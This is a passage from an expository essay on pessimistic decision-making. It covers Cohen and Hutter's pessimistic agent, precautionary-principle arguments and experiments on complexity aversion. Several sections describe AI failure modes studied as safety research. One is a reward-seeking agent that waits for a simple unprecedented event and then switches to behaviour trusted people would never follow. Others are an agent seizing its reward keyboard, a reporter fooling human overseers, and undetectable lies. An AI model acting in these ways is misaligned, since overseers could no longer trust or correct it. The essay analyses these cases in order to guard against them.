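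The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, and one β can protect against many events at once. Protection can fail only if the true model's weight falls a long way. If it never falls far enough to remove one event's copy, the copies that started with more weight also remain. A β that gives 99% protection against one event therefore gives 99% protection against all the events whose copies started with more weight, taken together.

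The agent also has no reason to cause E as a means to something else, because with the copy in the set, a policy that causes E has a pessimistic value of 0 after E occurs.

### What each extra bit costs

The bound depends on w, the prior weight of the copy, and a simplicity prior links that weight to the complexity of E. A program for the copy can consist of the program for the true world, a description of E and a few instructions that switch the reward to zero. Each extra bit in the description of E therefore roughly halves w. Ignoring the few fixed instructions, and writing w(μ) for the weight of the true model and K(E) for the description complexity of E,

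w ≈ w(μ) × 2^(−K(E))

To keep the chance of failure below δ, the agent needs

1 − β ≤ δ × w(μ) × 2^(−K(E))

For a 1% chance of failure and a true model that starts with half the agent's belief, the requirement is as follows.

| Bits needed to describe E | Prior weight of the copy | Largest allowed 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

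Ten extra bits divide 1 − β, the share of belief that the agent may ignore, by about a thousand.

A hundred bits is a short description. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits per character, so the sentence "The organism kills the region's bees" takes 288 bits, and the allowed 1 − β would be about 10⁻⁸⁹. A program that could recognise the event from raw observations would probably be longer, unless its language already had short terms for organisms and bees.

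Giving the true model half the belief is also generous. If its program took 1,000 bits, its initial weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and every figure in the table would shrink accordingly. Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the mentor take the first N actions and treating the agent's updated beliefs as its new prior. By then the true model's weight could be quite large, but the copy's weight would have grown in proportion, as long as the mentor had not caused E.

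This does not mean that complex events are more dangerous or more likely than simple ones. The number of possible descriptions doubles with each extra bit while the total belief stays the same, so the copy for any one complex event gets very little of it. The calculation shows how much pessimism the agent needs to avoid an event, but not whether the agent should avoid it.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not assume a simplicity prior. It holds for any prior that gives every model some weight, and it shows only that the ratio of the copy's weight to the true model's is some positive constant. Cohen made the connection with simplicity explicit in a February 2020 forum post introducing their agent: "The less simple E is, the higher β has to be."

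Under another prior, a particular complex event might need less pessimism than a simple one. Designers who feared a specific complex event could give its copy 1% of the agent's belief, and a β of 0.9999 would then be enough for a 99% guarantee. They could not do this for every event, because at that β the bound gives a 99% guarantee only when the copy has a weight of at least 0.01, and at most 100 models can have that much. Under any prior, therefore, a fixed β leaves all events beyond some level of complexity without the guarantee, so designers have to choose the event before choosing β. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, accordingly states the result for "any given novel event".

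The same arithmetic can work against designers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study agents that seek reward but have to stay close to the behaviour of an imitator, a model that has learned to predict what trusted people do. Developers train language models in roughly this way. With a prior based on program length, every program that predicts people's actions has a longer variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly.

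If the variant is Δ bits longer than the original, including the bits needed to describe E, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight for as long as E is unprecedented. The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to a sudden change in people's behaviour after some simple new event. A reward-seeking agent can wait for such an event and then switch to a policy that the trusted people would never follow, while still counting as fairly close to the imitator. The simple unprecedented events that this agent can exploit most easily are also the ones that a pessimistic agent can most easily guard against. In both cases, evidence from before E cannot rule out an exception that takes few bits to describe.

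### Recognising the event

The theorem also requires the copy to be among the agent's models, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. The copy must do everything the true model does and also check at every step whether E has happened. If the limit on total running time grows with the cube of the number of steps, each check can take time that grows with the square, because the total time for the checks then stays within the limit.

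This condition is separate from description length. In the earlier example of a stretch of ten thousand DNA letters, the copy fits within modest computing limits. But each letter is one of four, so a stretch with no pattern takes about 20,000 bits to describe, and the allowed 1 − β is about 10⁻⁶⁰²³. The spraying crew's shortest route needs far less pessimism, but the check could exceed the computing limits. The copy would then not be in the collection, and raising β would not help. The designers would have to allow the models more time or memory.

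Cohen's post gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event that nobody would want an agent to be the first to cause. Cohen claims that to avoid an unprecedented bad outcome, designers need to know only "an upper bound of the computational complexity of the bad outcome" and do not have to define the outcome formally. That bound is enough for choosing the collection of models, but to choose β, designers also need a rough estimate of the copy's weight. Under a simplicity prior, this means guessing the length of a description that they cannot write down. If they guess 10 bits too few, their 1 − β will be about a thousand times too large.

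### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that the true world-model is in the agent's collection. Cohen and Hutter consider this harmless when the collection includes everything a computer could in principle simulate. But the safety theorem restricts the collection to models that run within fixed limits, and the real world includes the agent's own computer and everything else. As the infra-Bayesians pointed out, no agent can expect to have a complete model of a world more complex than itself.

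With a prior over programs, though, the agent can avoid E even if all its models are wrong. Every model has its own copy, and Cohen and colleagues' argument about the imitator implies that the copies together make up at least 2^(−Δ) of the agent's belief as long as E is unprecedented. If 1 − β is smaller than that, the agent's set must include at least one copy, which is enough to reduce the pessimistic value of causing E to 0. With 10 extra bits, any 1 − β below about 0.00098 is small enough, whichever model is true. The theorem's bound is stricter because it is based on only the true model's copy and allows for bad luck. Under both bounds, each extra bit halves the share of belief that the agent may ignore.

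The theorem applies whether E is good or bad. If E is a record harvest, there is a copy in which all reward stops after the first record harvest, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not be the first to produce such a harvest. Some events, such as the millionth step, happen whatever the agent does. If the copy for that event is in the set when the step arrives, every action has a pessimistic value of 0, so the mentor has to choose. A normal reward after the step then refutes the copy.

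The agent will not soon run out of unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one from your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars likewise keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. In a comment on Cohen's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a method which ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

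The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor releases an organism and a good harvest follows, this refutes the copy in which any release ends all reward. The agent may then release more organisms, even if a later release would upset the ecosystem. Some protection remains, because "the hundredth release" is also an unprecedented event with its own copy. But specifying a number that large takes about 7 more bits, so the agent would need a 1 − β about 128 times smaller.

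An agent can also bring an event very close without causing it. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose heads, which gives a reward of 1, or tails, which gives 0.5. An observer tries to work out whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads, and E happens when the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. But Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so E is certain to happen eventually. When β is high, this is compatible with the precedent theorem only if the choice that finally convinces the observer is usually one of the mentor's coin tosses. By then, the agent's own choices have supplied nearly all the evidence.

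Delayed effects are probably the most serious gap for the pest decision. Suppose the authorities release the organism and the region's bees die three years later. If E is "an observation shows that the bees are dead", E happens at the next action after that observation, whatever that action is. Every action then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the mentor chooses one, and the theorem's guarantee technically holds without the release ever counting as a cause of E.

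The copy for this event may still discourage the release, because the agent plans ahead. Suppose reward measures only the harvest, γ is 0.9 per season, and the average reward per season is 0.68 with the organism and 0.4 with the old treatment. If the true model predicts that the bees will die three seasons after a release, the release is worth 0.68 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 0.18, under the copy, so the agent keeps the old treatment. If it predicts that they will die after ten seasons, the release is worth about 0.44, and this copy no longer gives the agent a reason to refuse.

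Cohen fixes this by redefining the event as "the agent takes an action which eventually causes E", with at least some chosen probability. This event happens as soon as the agent acts, so the theorem applies to it. Its description can be fairly short, because the copy already contains a program for the true world and can use it to look ahead. But looking ahead takes computing time, since the copy would have to work through possible futures at every step, and Cohen concedes that the new event may fall outside the limits that the original one met.

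### Complexity relative to rival models

The theorem gives a level of pessimism that is enough to avoid an event, but less is often enough. The copy is only one of the models that could deter the agent, and a more natural model may have much more weight. Cohen's post describes an agent whose operators reward it by typing on a keyboard. Under one model, reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. Under another, it depends on which keys are pressed, so the best policy is to seize the keyboard. Doing so would displease the operators, so it has a low pessimistic value if the first model is in the set. Cohen expects that including the first model requires a much lower β than the theorem would require for the event in which everyone is about to die.

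Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a practical version of the agent, in which a second program, called the Adversary, supplies the world-model. The Adversary searches for a model that gives the agent low rewards but fits past observations almost as well as the best available model. Designers can also penalize complex models. Giving the Adversary more leeway to choose a model that fits less well makes the agent more pessimistic.

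Cohen applies this to lying. Suppose the agent's training data contain many lies, all of which earned the lowest possible reward. One model that fits the data assigns that reward to every lie. Another assigns it only to lies a human could recognise. The first is the cautionary model, because under the second the agent could earn a higher reward by telling a lie that no human could recognise.

If the two models fit the data equally well, and the agent considers no others, a simplicity prior divides belief between them according to the difference in their lengths.

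| Length of the cautionary model compared with its rival | Its share of belief | β needed to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | About 0.999 |
| 3 bits longer | 11% | About 0.89 |
| The same | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% | Any |

"The agent tells a lie that no human could detect" is a complex event, so the theorem's bound would require a β extremely close to 1 to guard against it. But a modest β can be enough as long as no lie in the data has gone unpunished, because the simple model in which every lie earns the lowest reward also covers undetectable lies. Adding the same number of bits to both models does not change how they compare, and this cautionary model may well be shorter than its rival, which also needs an account of what humans can recognise.

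Designers can therefore reduce the pessimism they need by making the dangerous models more complex. The post illustrates this with a puzzle from the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, in which an AI system guards a diamond and a separate program reports whether the diamond is still there. Training might produce an honest program, which bases its reports on the guarding system's own information. It might instead produce one that reports what a human watching the video would believe, and a clever thief could fool that program. Many proposed solutions make the program that can be fooled more complex without eliminating it. This still helps a pessimist, who raises the alarm if any program in the set reports that the diamond is gone, so the honest program only has to be plausible enough to enter the set.

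The pest authorities can use a simple cautionary model in the same way. Releasing an organism with one particular stretch of DNA is a complex event, but "the first release of any new organism" includes it and takes far fewer bits to describe. An agent that will not be the first to cause the broader event will not cause the narrower one either. However, it will also refuse to release every harmless organism, and this protection ends as soon as the mentor makes one successful release. After that, guarding against a danger specific to one organism may require a cautionary model that describes it in detail.

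A lower β also lets the agent ignore some absurd dangers. *Safety cases for Pessimism* gives the example of a model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The extra bits needed to specify the ferries and the day make this model less plausible than its rivals, and a moderately pessimistic agent can leave it out. But a β low enough to exclude this model also excludes models of real dangers that need as many extra bits, such as an organism that is harmless except in one unusual combination of soil, weather and crop.

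## Whether complexity and novelty justify more pessimism

The precedent theorem applies to both good and bad events. If the authorities want to treat the organism more warily than the substitute because it is new or because ecosystems are complicated, they need an argument that connects those features with harm.

### When a bare possibility should count

Opponents of the release may have no objection more specific than that the organism could do harm. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B would be bad, so nobody should do A. Such an argument can be good enough. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think that it is, but he should still stop. One reason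 is that he loses nothing by stopping, whereas authorities that reject the organism may get a harvest worth 40 instead of 100.

Anyone can produce any number of these arguments, since almost any act could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson therefore looks for features that make an unspecified danger more serious. In 1996 he proposed three: the novelty of the act, effects with no clear limits in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance.

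The organism has all three features. Nobody has released it before, so experience cannot rule out unexpected harm. It breeds and travels, so the damage might spread beyond the region or outlast the season. And it enters an ecosystem whose species keep one another in check, so a small change could have large effects elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes our limited knowledge of unique complex systems, such as the climate and the world economy, as a major problem for knowledge about risk. Engineers can learn how often a component fails from long experience with many copies, but no such experience is available for the biosphere, because there is only one.

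These premises support the claim that surprises are more likely, or larger, but not that they will be bad. Hansson himself rejects a similar argument against research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a target organ. The devices are new and might prove toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing therapies.

A defender of the criteria can answer that if the authorities hold back, they can still release the organism later should it turn out to be wonderful, but once they release it, they cannot take it back if it turns out to be terrible. This is probably the best reason for giving the criteria weight. However, it supports waiting only while the authorities are learning something, and the farmers lose part of their crop each season they wait.

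Hansson later built the criteria into a five-step procedure. The authorities first collect possibility arguments on every side, including arguments about benefits. Scientists then examine these arguments, which may turn some into ordinary risk estimates and refute others. In 1969, for example, some people feared that a substance called polywater would replace all natural water on Earth and end life. As Hansson recounts in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), its supposed properties were chemically implausible, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. The surviving arguments then go through two symmetry tests. Next, the authorities judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by their novelty, reach and effect on complex systems. Finally, they imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures and choose an act they could still defend.

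An argument fails the test of alternative effects if the same act could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. A brain implant might let someone control another person's behaviour, but it might also restore movement to a disabled person. An argument fails the test of alternative causes if an equally bad result is just as plausible without the act. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't, but any useful new technology could create such a divide.

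The worry that the organism will carry a virus to the bees probably passes both tests. Imported animals do carry diseases, nobody has suggested a way for the organism to protect bees, and the old treatment cannot carry a virus. The worry that a release will start a quarrel with a neighbouring region fails, because chemical spray drifting over the border could start one too.

The tests do not require probabilities, but they assume that an opposite effect defeats the original worry even if nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible. Possibilities that nobody can rank by plausibility therefore cancel each other in Hansson's procedure, whereas maximin would base the decision on the worse one. His procedure calls for caution about dangers that someone can describe well enough to compare, but it gives much less support to caution about the organism's undescribed effects, since undescribed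 benefits are just as possible.

### Whether disturbances do more harm than good

Opponents of the release could fill this gap by showing that undescribed effects are usually bad. One argument is that working arrangements, such as a healthy ecosystem or a running engine, are vastly outnumbered by bad ones, so an unplanned change is more likely to spoil a working arrangement than to improve it.

A multiple-choice test can show how far this argument holds. Suppose each of 100 questions has five options, and someone picks one answer at random and changes it to one of the other four options. A correct answer always becomes wrong, but a wrong answer becomes right only a quarter of the time.

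| Correct answers before the change | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| 90 | −0.875 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.19 |

The argument holds for the good answer sheet but reverses for the very bad one. The turning point is 20, the average score from pure guessing. Someone whose situation is worse than chance has a reason to welcome a random disturbance. A region that still yields a harvest worth 40 is probably far above that point, even if farmers losing crops to a pest might feel they are below it. Most places where people live are probably far above it too, so the argument usually holds in practice.

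The authorities chose the organism because it eats the pest, so the release is not a random change. But the argument still applies to the organism's side effects, which nobody chose.

The length of the test does not affect the average loss. With 1,000 questions and 900 correct answers, one random change still lowers the score by 0.875 marks on average, so the size of a system is not in itself a reason for pessimism. Because the argument is about an average, it supports giving the catch-all a utility somewhat below the region's current value, which an expected utility maximiser can do without a worst-case rule. Opponents who want a worst-case rule must show that a single disturbance can do disproportionate damage, as it would if one wrong answer could spoil all the others.

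### Ruin in connected systems

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that even a minute probability of ruin outweighs any finite benefit. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out. Because the harm lasts forever, they treat it as infinite. They also argue that someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in 10,000 each time, the probability of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and 95% after 30,000.

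Connections between the parts of a system explain how a local act could have such a result. Many small, independent harms average out, so no single day can account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. But where harms spread, as in pandemics, invasions by foreign species and financial crises, one event can exceed all the others combined. Past records are a poor guide to connected systems. Economic data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation", which ended in the crash of 2008.

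Taleb and colleagues conclude that where the harm could be both systemic and irreversible, anyone who proposes an act must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops but regard the possible harm from nuclear power as more limited and better understood.

This is narrower than pessimism about complexity. Damage in a complex but sealed glasshouse stays inside, while a simple organism that spreads along trade routes could reach every continent. On a project page also called *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues do write that gene transfer makes us jump one computational complexity class. But a problem can be hard to compute without being dangerous, so the case for expecting ruin still depends on how harm spreads.

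Treating ruin as infinitely bad is the weakest part of the argument. If the old treatment also has some chance, however small, of ruining soils everywhere, then both acts have infinite expected harm and nobody can compare them on that basis. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. But they also hold that uncertainty about whether a probability is zero makes the expected harm infinite, and nobody can be certain about a chemical that farmers have used for only a few decades. They could instead prefer the act with the lowest probability of ruin, without treating ruin as infinitely bad. That rule would be usable, but it needs rough probabilities, and a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of ruin could outweigh a region's whole food supply.

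The claim that small risks add up to certain ruin also assumes that the risk stays the same. If the first release carried a risk of one in 10,000, and the authorities learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000.

Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, understands the argument to depend on a scenario in which genes from a modified crop make other crops so desirable that farmers all over the world plant the same one, and humanity starves when a new disease destroys it. The group objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints.

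In a reply to another biologist, *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and colleagues say that they did not perform a statistical analysis, which would have depended on biological experiments. They accuse critics who cite biological studies of the "carpenter fallacy", the mistake of discussing carpentry where it isn't relevant. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) liked this reply and is generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, though he doesn't agree with everything Taleb writes.

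The reply is right that mathematics can show what follows if harm spreads without limit, but biologists have to establish whether a gene or an organism can spread that far. Taleb and colleagues effectively accept this when they say that scientific analysis can determine whether a risk is systemic. If the organism can survive only in the region's climate, their argument does not apply to it.

Hansson draws the opposite lesson from the history of genetic modification. Researchers suspended some experiments in July 1974, agreed in February 1975 that they could manage the dangers, and resumed work under safeguards. He thinks massive evidence has since proved them right, and complains that activists still describe the technology as new and largely unknown. Taleb and colleagues would reply that a clean record proves nothing about ruin, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to help. But they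 cannot apply this principle strictly, since they trust natural variation because of its own clean record. The disagreement is therefore over how long a record has to be. Novelty deserves some weight here, because a new organism has no record.

### Possibilities missing from the list

Another reason for caution is that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes they haven't listed. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various problems would stop a car from starting. People who saw a full list of causes assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". People who saw a list with several major causes removed should have assigned about 47% to that category, but they assigned only about 14%. Michael Smithson and Yakov Ben-Haim, who study decisions under severe uncertainty, advise planners to prepare for more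 surprises than they intuitively expect.

The finding supports giving surprises a higher probability, which is different from assuming the worst about them. Suppose the authorities first give the organism a 5% chance of undescribed effects and raise it to 20% after learning about the experiment, while the substitute's chance stays at 1%. Past surprises had an average utility of 15, but a pessimist would value every surprise at 0.

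| | Surprises valued at 15 | Surprises valued at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Organism, 5% chance of surprises | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Organism, 20% chance of surprises | 57.4 | 54.4 |
| Substitute, 1% chance of surprises | 55.6 | 55.4 |

Correcting the probability lowers the organism's value by 8 points, but it still ranks above the substitute. The substitute ranks higher only if the authorities are also pessimistic about the value of the surprises. If past surprises had averaged 80, the same correction would have raised the organism's value.

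People who underestimate how often surprises occur may also underestimate how bad they are. If so, the remedy would be to lower the estimated average outcome, using whatever evidence there is about the size of the error. Smithson and Ben-Haim's practical advice is mainly to stay flexible by keeping several options open and favouring acts whose consequences people can observe and steer. For the organism, this suggests a trial on an isolated farm with a sterile strain, which an optimist could also support.

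The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to avoid giving a probability to things nobody has thought of. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (2026) explains that his decision-maker combines each possible gain or loss with a degree of disbelief in it, called potential surprise, then ranks each choice by the gain and the loss that stand out. An outcome considered "perfectly possible" has a potential surprise of zero. Because the ranking uses both a gain and a loss, Shackle's decision-maker takes missing possibilities seriously without looking only at the worst outcome.

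### Whether unforeseen benefits cancel unforeseen harms

If the authorities have no more reason to expect unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits, they might treat the two as canceling out and decide on the described effects alone. The organism then comes out ahead, 68 to 56. Hansson's warning about biased selection strengthens the objection. When passionate or wealthy groups campaign on only one side of an issue, the public hears only the possibilities that favor that side and may take this for evidence.

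Some recent work on unawareness also rejects the cancellation. Having no reason to expect more harm than benefit is different from having a reason to expect equal amounts, just as not knowing the mix of balls in Ellsberg's second urn is different from knowing that half are black. In addition, inspectors looking for hazards will mostly find hazards, while the firm that sells the organism will mostly find benefits, so neither set of findings is a fair sample of what remains undiscovered.

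In the earlier calculation, with a 10% chance of surprises from the organism and a 1% chance from the substitute, the organism ranked higher unless surprises were worth less than −64 on average. If the authorities can't rule out any average between −200 and 100, the organism could be worth anything from 41 to 71 and the substitute anything from 53 to 56. Neither is better across the whole range. The critics of cancellation say the authorities should then suspend judgment instead of choosing a middle value.

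This helps pessimists less than it may appear to. They would choose the substitute because its lowest value is higher, but an optimist could choose the organism for its 71 with as much justification. Irreversibility could favour the pessimists if the authorities can expect to learn more before they have to decide.

### When refusing is also a risk

Refusing an option can also have unprecedented outcomes, although pessimists often treat refusal as safe. Suppose the authorities are so worried about undescribed harms that they ban both the organism and chemical spraying. The region's fields would go untreated for the first time in decades. The pest could spread without any clear limit, and the other insects, which have adjusted to the spray, would have to reach a new balance. Hansson's three criteria therefore count against the ban as well as the release.

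Keeping the old treatment is safer, but not completely safe. The pest could evolve resistance, an outcome the payoff table doesn't include.

Precautions can also outlast the danger that justified them. In the early 1980s, countries around the world banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. According to Hansson, newer testing methods have made a lifelong ban unnecessary, although a shorter waiting period is still needed. Many countries still had the lifelong ban in 2020, even though it provided no additional protection and contributed to a shortage of donors. The harm from such a shortage is easy to leave out of a list of worst cases, because nobody can trace a particular patient's harm to the ban.

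A formal pessimist has the same problem. Cohen and Hutter's agent treats "the first season without treatment" as an event like any other, and if it is sufficiently pessimistic, it will expect disaster from it. If it expects disaster from every act, its mentor has to choose. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, which ensures that the mentor has to choose only a finite number of times. The authorities have no mentor, so if each of their options could end in disaster, they can no longer decide by the rule "avoid the worst" and have to compare how likely the disasters are or how bad they would be.

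### How the description affects the answer

Whether an act is unprecedented depends on how someone describes it. Every harvest is the first of its year. The organism would be the first of its species to live in the region, but people have released other organisms to control pests before. Anyone who argues from novelty therefore needs a reason to prefer one description to another. The usual reason is causal, so the species matters more than the date because species differ in what they eat.

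Complexity has the same weakness if it is measured by the length of a description, because that length depends on vocabulary. Ecologists use the term "trophic cascade" for a change in one species that alters the numbers of many others along a food chain. A chemist might need a paragraph to describe this, but might have a single word for a residue that an ecologist could describe only at length. If people should be more pessimistic about harms with longer descriptions, the chemist should be warier of the organism and the ecologist warier of the old treatment, even though they agree on all the facts. Fixing a language in advance would stop people from choosing one to suit their conclusion, but it would not show that harms with longer descriptions in that language are more dangerous.

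### An adversary that prefers simple stories

Fudenberg and Mudekereza, in a paper from March 2026, reverse the usual link between complexity and fear. Their agent is most afraid of acts with a simple way to fail. They start from the multiplier criterion, in which Nature pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and add a charge for complicated distributions:

value of act a = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + (1/λ) R(p‖q_a) + μ H(p) }

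Here q_a is the reference model for the act. The parameter λ measures distrust of that model and equals 1/θ in the earlier notation (it is unrelated to Hurwicz's degree of optimism). H(p) is the entropy of Nature's distribution, the sum over outcomes of −p × ln(p). Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 0.693 when two outcomes are equally likely. When μ is positive, the penalty is smaller for distributions that concentrate on a few outcomes.

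In their example, a risky act yields 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if it is bad, and the reference model gives the good outcome a probability of 0.7. A safe act yields 7/12 (about 0.583) either way. With λ = 1, their solution gives the following values.

| μ | Worst-case chance of the good outcome | Value of the risky act | Value of the safe act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.5843 | 0.5833 |
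| 0.4 | 0.437 | 0.8596 | 0.8606 |

Both values rise with μ because the entropy penalty adds to the score, so only the comparison within each row matters. The agent takes the risky act when μ is 0 and the safe act when μ is 0.4, because Nature then assigns the risky act a more concentrated and more pessimistic probability distribution. The switch occurs when μ is about 0.24. The margins are tiny because the safe payoff is almost exactly at the point of indifference.

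The switch also depends on how the analyst divides probability between the safe act's good and bad outcomes, which seems irrelevant because both yield the same payoff. Fudenberg and Mudekereza's reference model for the safe act gives them equal probability. If it used the risky act's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the safe act would be worth only about 0.809 when μ is 0.4, and the agent would keep the risky act.

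The same thing happens with failures. Suppose two acts each yield 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. One has a single way to fail, and the other has two, each with probability 0.15. When μ is 0, both are worth 0.584. When μ is 0.4, the act with one way to fail is worth 0.860 and the other 1.000. Fudenberg and Mudekereza use this effect to explain why investors might favour domestic assets, if they associate foreign losses with one memorable crisis. But an analyst could also produce the effect by splitting "the crop fails" into "the crop fails in the north" and "the crop fails in the south".

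Their agent is not always more cautious. If every act is risky, a higher μ favours acts whose bad outcomes are spread over many possibilities. A higher μ might count against the organism because its failure can be described briefly, as "it eats the crop". If the main worry is instead many small ecological effects, a higher μ could favour the organism.

A preference for simple explanations can stop the harmful switching between policies described earlier, such as a central bank's repeated moves between fixing and floating its currency. Fudenberg and Mudekereza find that ending the switching raises long-run payoffs where the safe act is better, but that the preference can also cause losses.

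### How this fits the precedent theorem

According to the precedent theorem, avoiding a more complex event requires more pessimism, but Fudenberg and Mudekereza's agent worries less about complicated failures. The two results are compatible because Cohen and Hutter fix the event and work out how high β must be for it to deter the agent, while Fudenberg and Mudekereza fix the agent's distrust of its model and look at which failures deter it.

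In both cases, a bad scenario counts for less when it is more complex. An agent with a fixed level of pessimism will therefore guard against simple disasters but may ignore complicated ones. To guard against those too, it has to become more pessimistic.

The two measures of complexity can still rank particular cases differently. In one story, a virus with a specific sequence of ten thousand DNA letters will certainly kill the bees. This story has an entropy of 0, because only one thing can happen, but it takes about 20,000 bits to write out. In another, a separate fair coin flip determines whether each of a hundred farms loses its crop. This story takes one line to write out, but its entropy is about 69 nats. In Fudenberg and Mudekereza's model, Nature would face no extra penalty for choosing the virus story and a large one for choosing the coin story, while a simplicity prior would give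 far more weight to the coin story.

Raising β until the set includes the virus story would also bring in every model with more weight than that story, including many simpler ones in which the old treatment fails. An agent pessimistic enough to consider the virus story might no longer see any advantage in refusing the organism.

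## How people value complex and unfamiliar prospects

People who distrust the organism may simply dislike options that are hard to think about, and not be reasoning about ruin or missing possibilities. Economists and psychologists have looked for such a dislike since the 1990s, mostly with small lotteries whose outcomes and odds they control.

### Lotteries with more outcomes

Steffen Huck and Georg Weizsäcker (1999) and Doron Sonsino and colleagues (2002) reported that people tend to avoid lotteries with many outcomes. Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024), in *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*, point out that the complicated lottery was also the better one in most of the earlier problems. People who found it confusing and picked at random would choose it only half the time, so they would look averse to complexity without disliking it.

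Oberholzer and colleagues therefore paired each two-outcome lottery with a seven-outcome lottery that had the same expected value, spread and skewness. In their first experiment, 108 students in Geneva named the lowest price at which they would sell each lottery. The average price was 98.2 for the simple lotteries and 97.7 for the complex ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The students were less accurate with the complex lotteries, though, setting prices about 31% further from the expected value.

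In the second experiment, 272 adults from across the United States priced lotteries and chose between pairs of them. They priced simple lotteries about 2.7% higher than complex ones. When choosing, they found a complex lottery as attractive as a simple one only if its expected value was 7.4% higher. In these pairs, the complex lottery was worth less than the simple one as often as it was worth more, so random choice alone could not explain the bias.

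People probably avoid complex lotteries largely to save effort. The screen displayed one lottery at a time, and people could choose after barely looking at the complicated one. Those who looked at each lottery in proportion to its number of outcomes, about 3.5 times as long for seven outcomes as for two, did not avoid the complicated one. People also look longer at things they like, so their preference may have caused the longer looking. But effort would explain why the bias was smaller when people priced lotteries, because they had to look at each one to price it.

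These effects are small compared with the gaps in the pest example. If the payoffs were in millions of dollars and the full 7.4% were deducted from the organism alone, its expected value under the hopeful forecast would fall from 68 to about 63, still above the substitute's 56. The dislike of complexity may also fade with practice. *Complexity Aversion* (2024) cites an experiment by Peter Moffatt and colleagues in which it declined over repeated rounds.

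Economists often model this dislike as a penalty for complexity. In Principi's version, a lottery's value is its expected utility minus k times its complexity, where k is negative for people who enjoy complexity. If the seasons are equally likely and the complexity scores are those given earlier, the organism ranks first when k is below about 0.17, the substitute when k is between 0.17 and 0.75, and the old treatment when k is above 0.75.

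Principi's score cannot explain why people avoided the seven-outcome lotteries in the study by Oberholzer and colleagues. The score measures distance between outcomes, and the study held spread constant. For a given standard deviation, a lottery with two equally likely outcomes has the largest possible average distance from its midpoint, so the score would usually rate it as more complex than its seven-outcome partner. A penalty for each extra outcome could explain this avoidance, but *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) found that rules of thumb predicted most people's choices better than utility formulas adjusted for complexity.

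### Complicated odds and unknown odds

Someone who avoids Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix of balls may dislike unknown odds or having to think through every possible mix. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, tried to separate these two explanations by having about 700 students rank four bets on the colour of a chip.

In the first wave, the simplest bet was on drawing a white chip from a bag with five white chips and three black ones. The next two bets gave white the same five in eight chance but added steps. In one, a coin toss picked one of two bags, and in the other, two tosses picked one of four. The last bet used a bag with six chips of unknown colour and two of a colour the student chose. This bet was at least as good as the first whatever the student believed about the unknown chips, because the student could add chips of the colour they expected to be more common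 and bet on that colour.

The second wave used simpler bets, all with a three in four chance of winning. A die roll determined which of two or three bags was used, and the unknown bag held only two chips, one of the student's chosen colour and one of unknown colour.

| Preference, with the smaller prize | First wave (181 students) | Second wave (227 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Single known bag over two-bag draw | 70% | 59% |
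| Single known bag over unknown bag | 81% | 80% |
| Two-bag draw over the more complicated draw | 62% | 47% |
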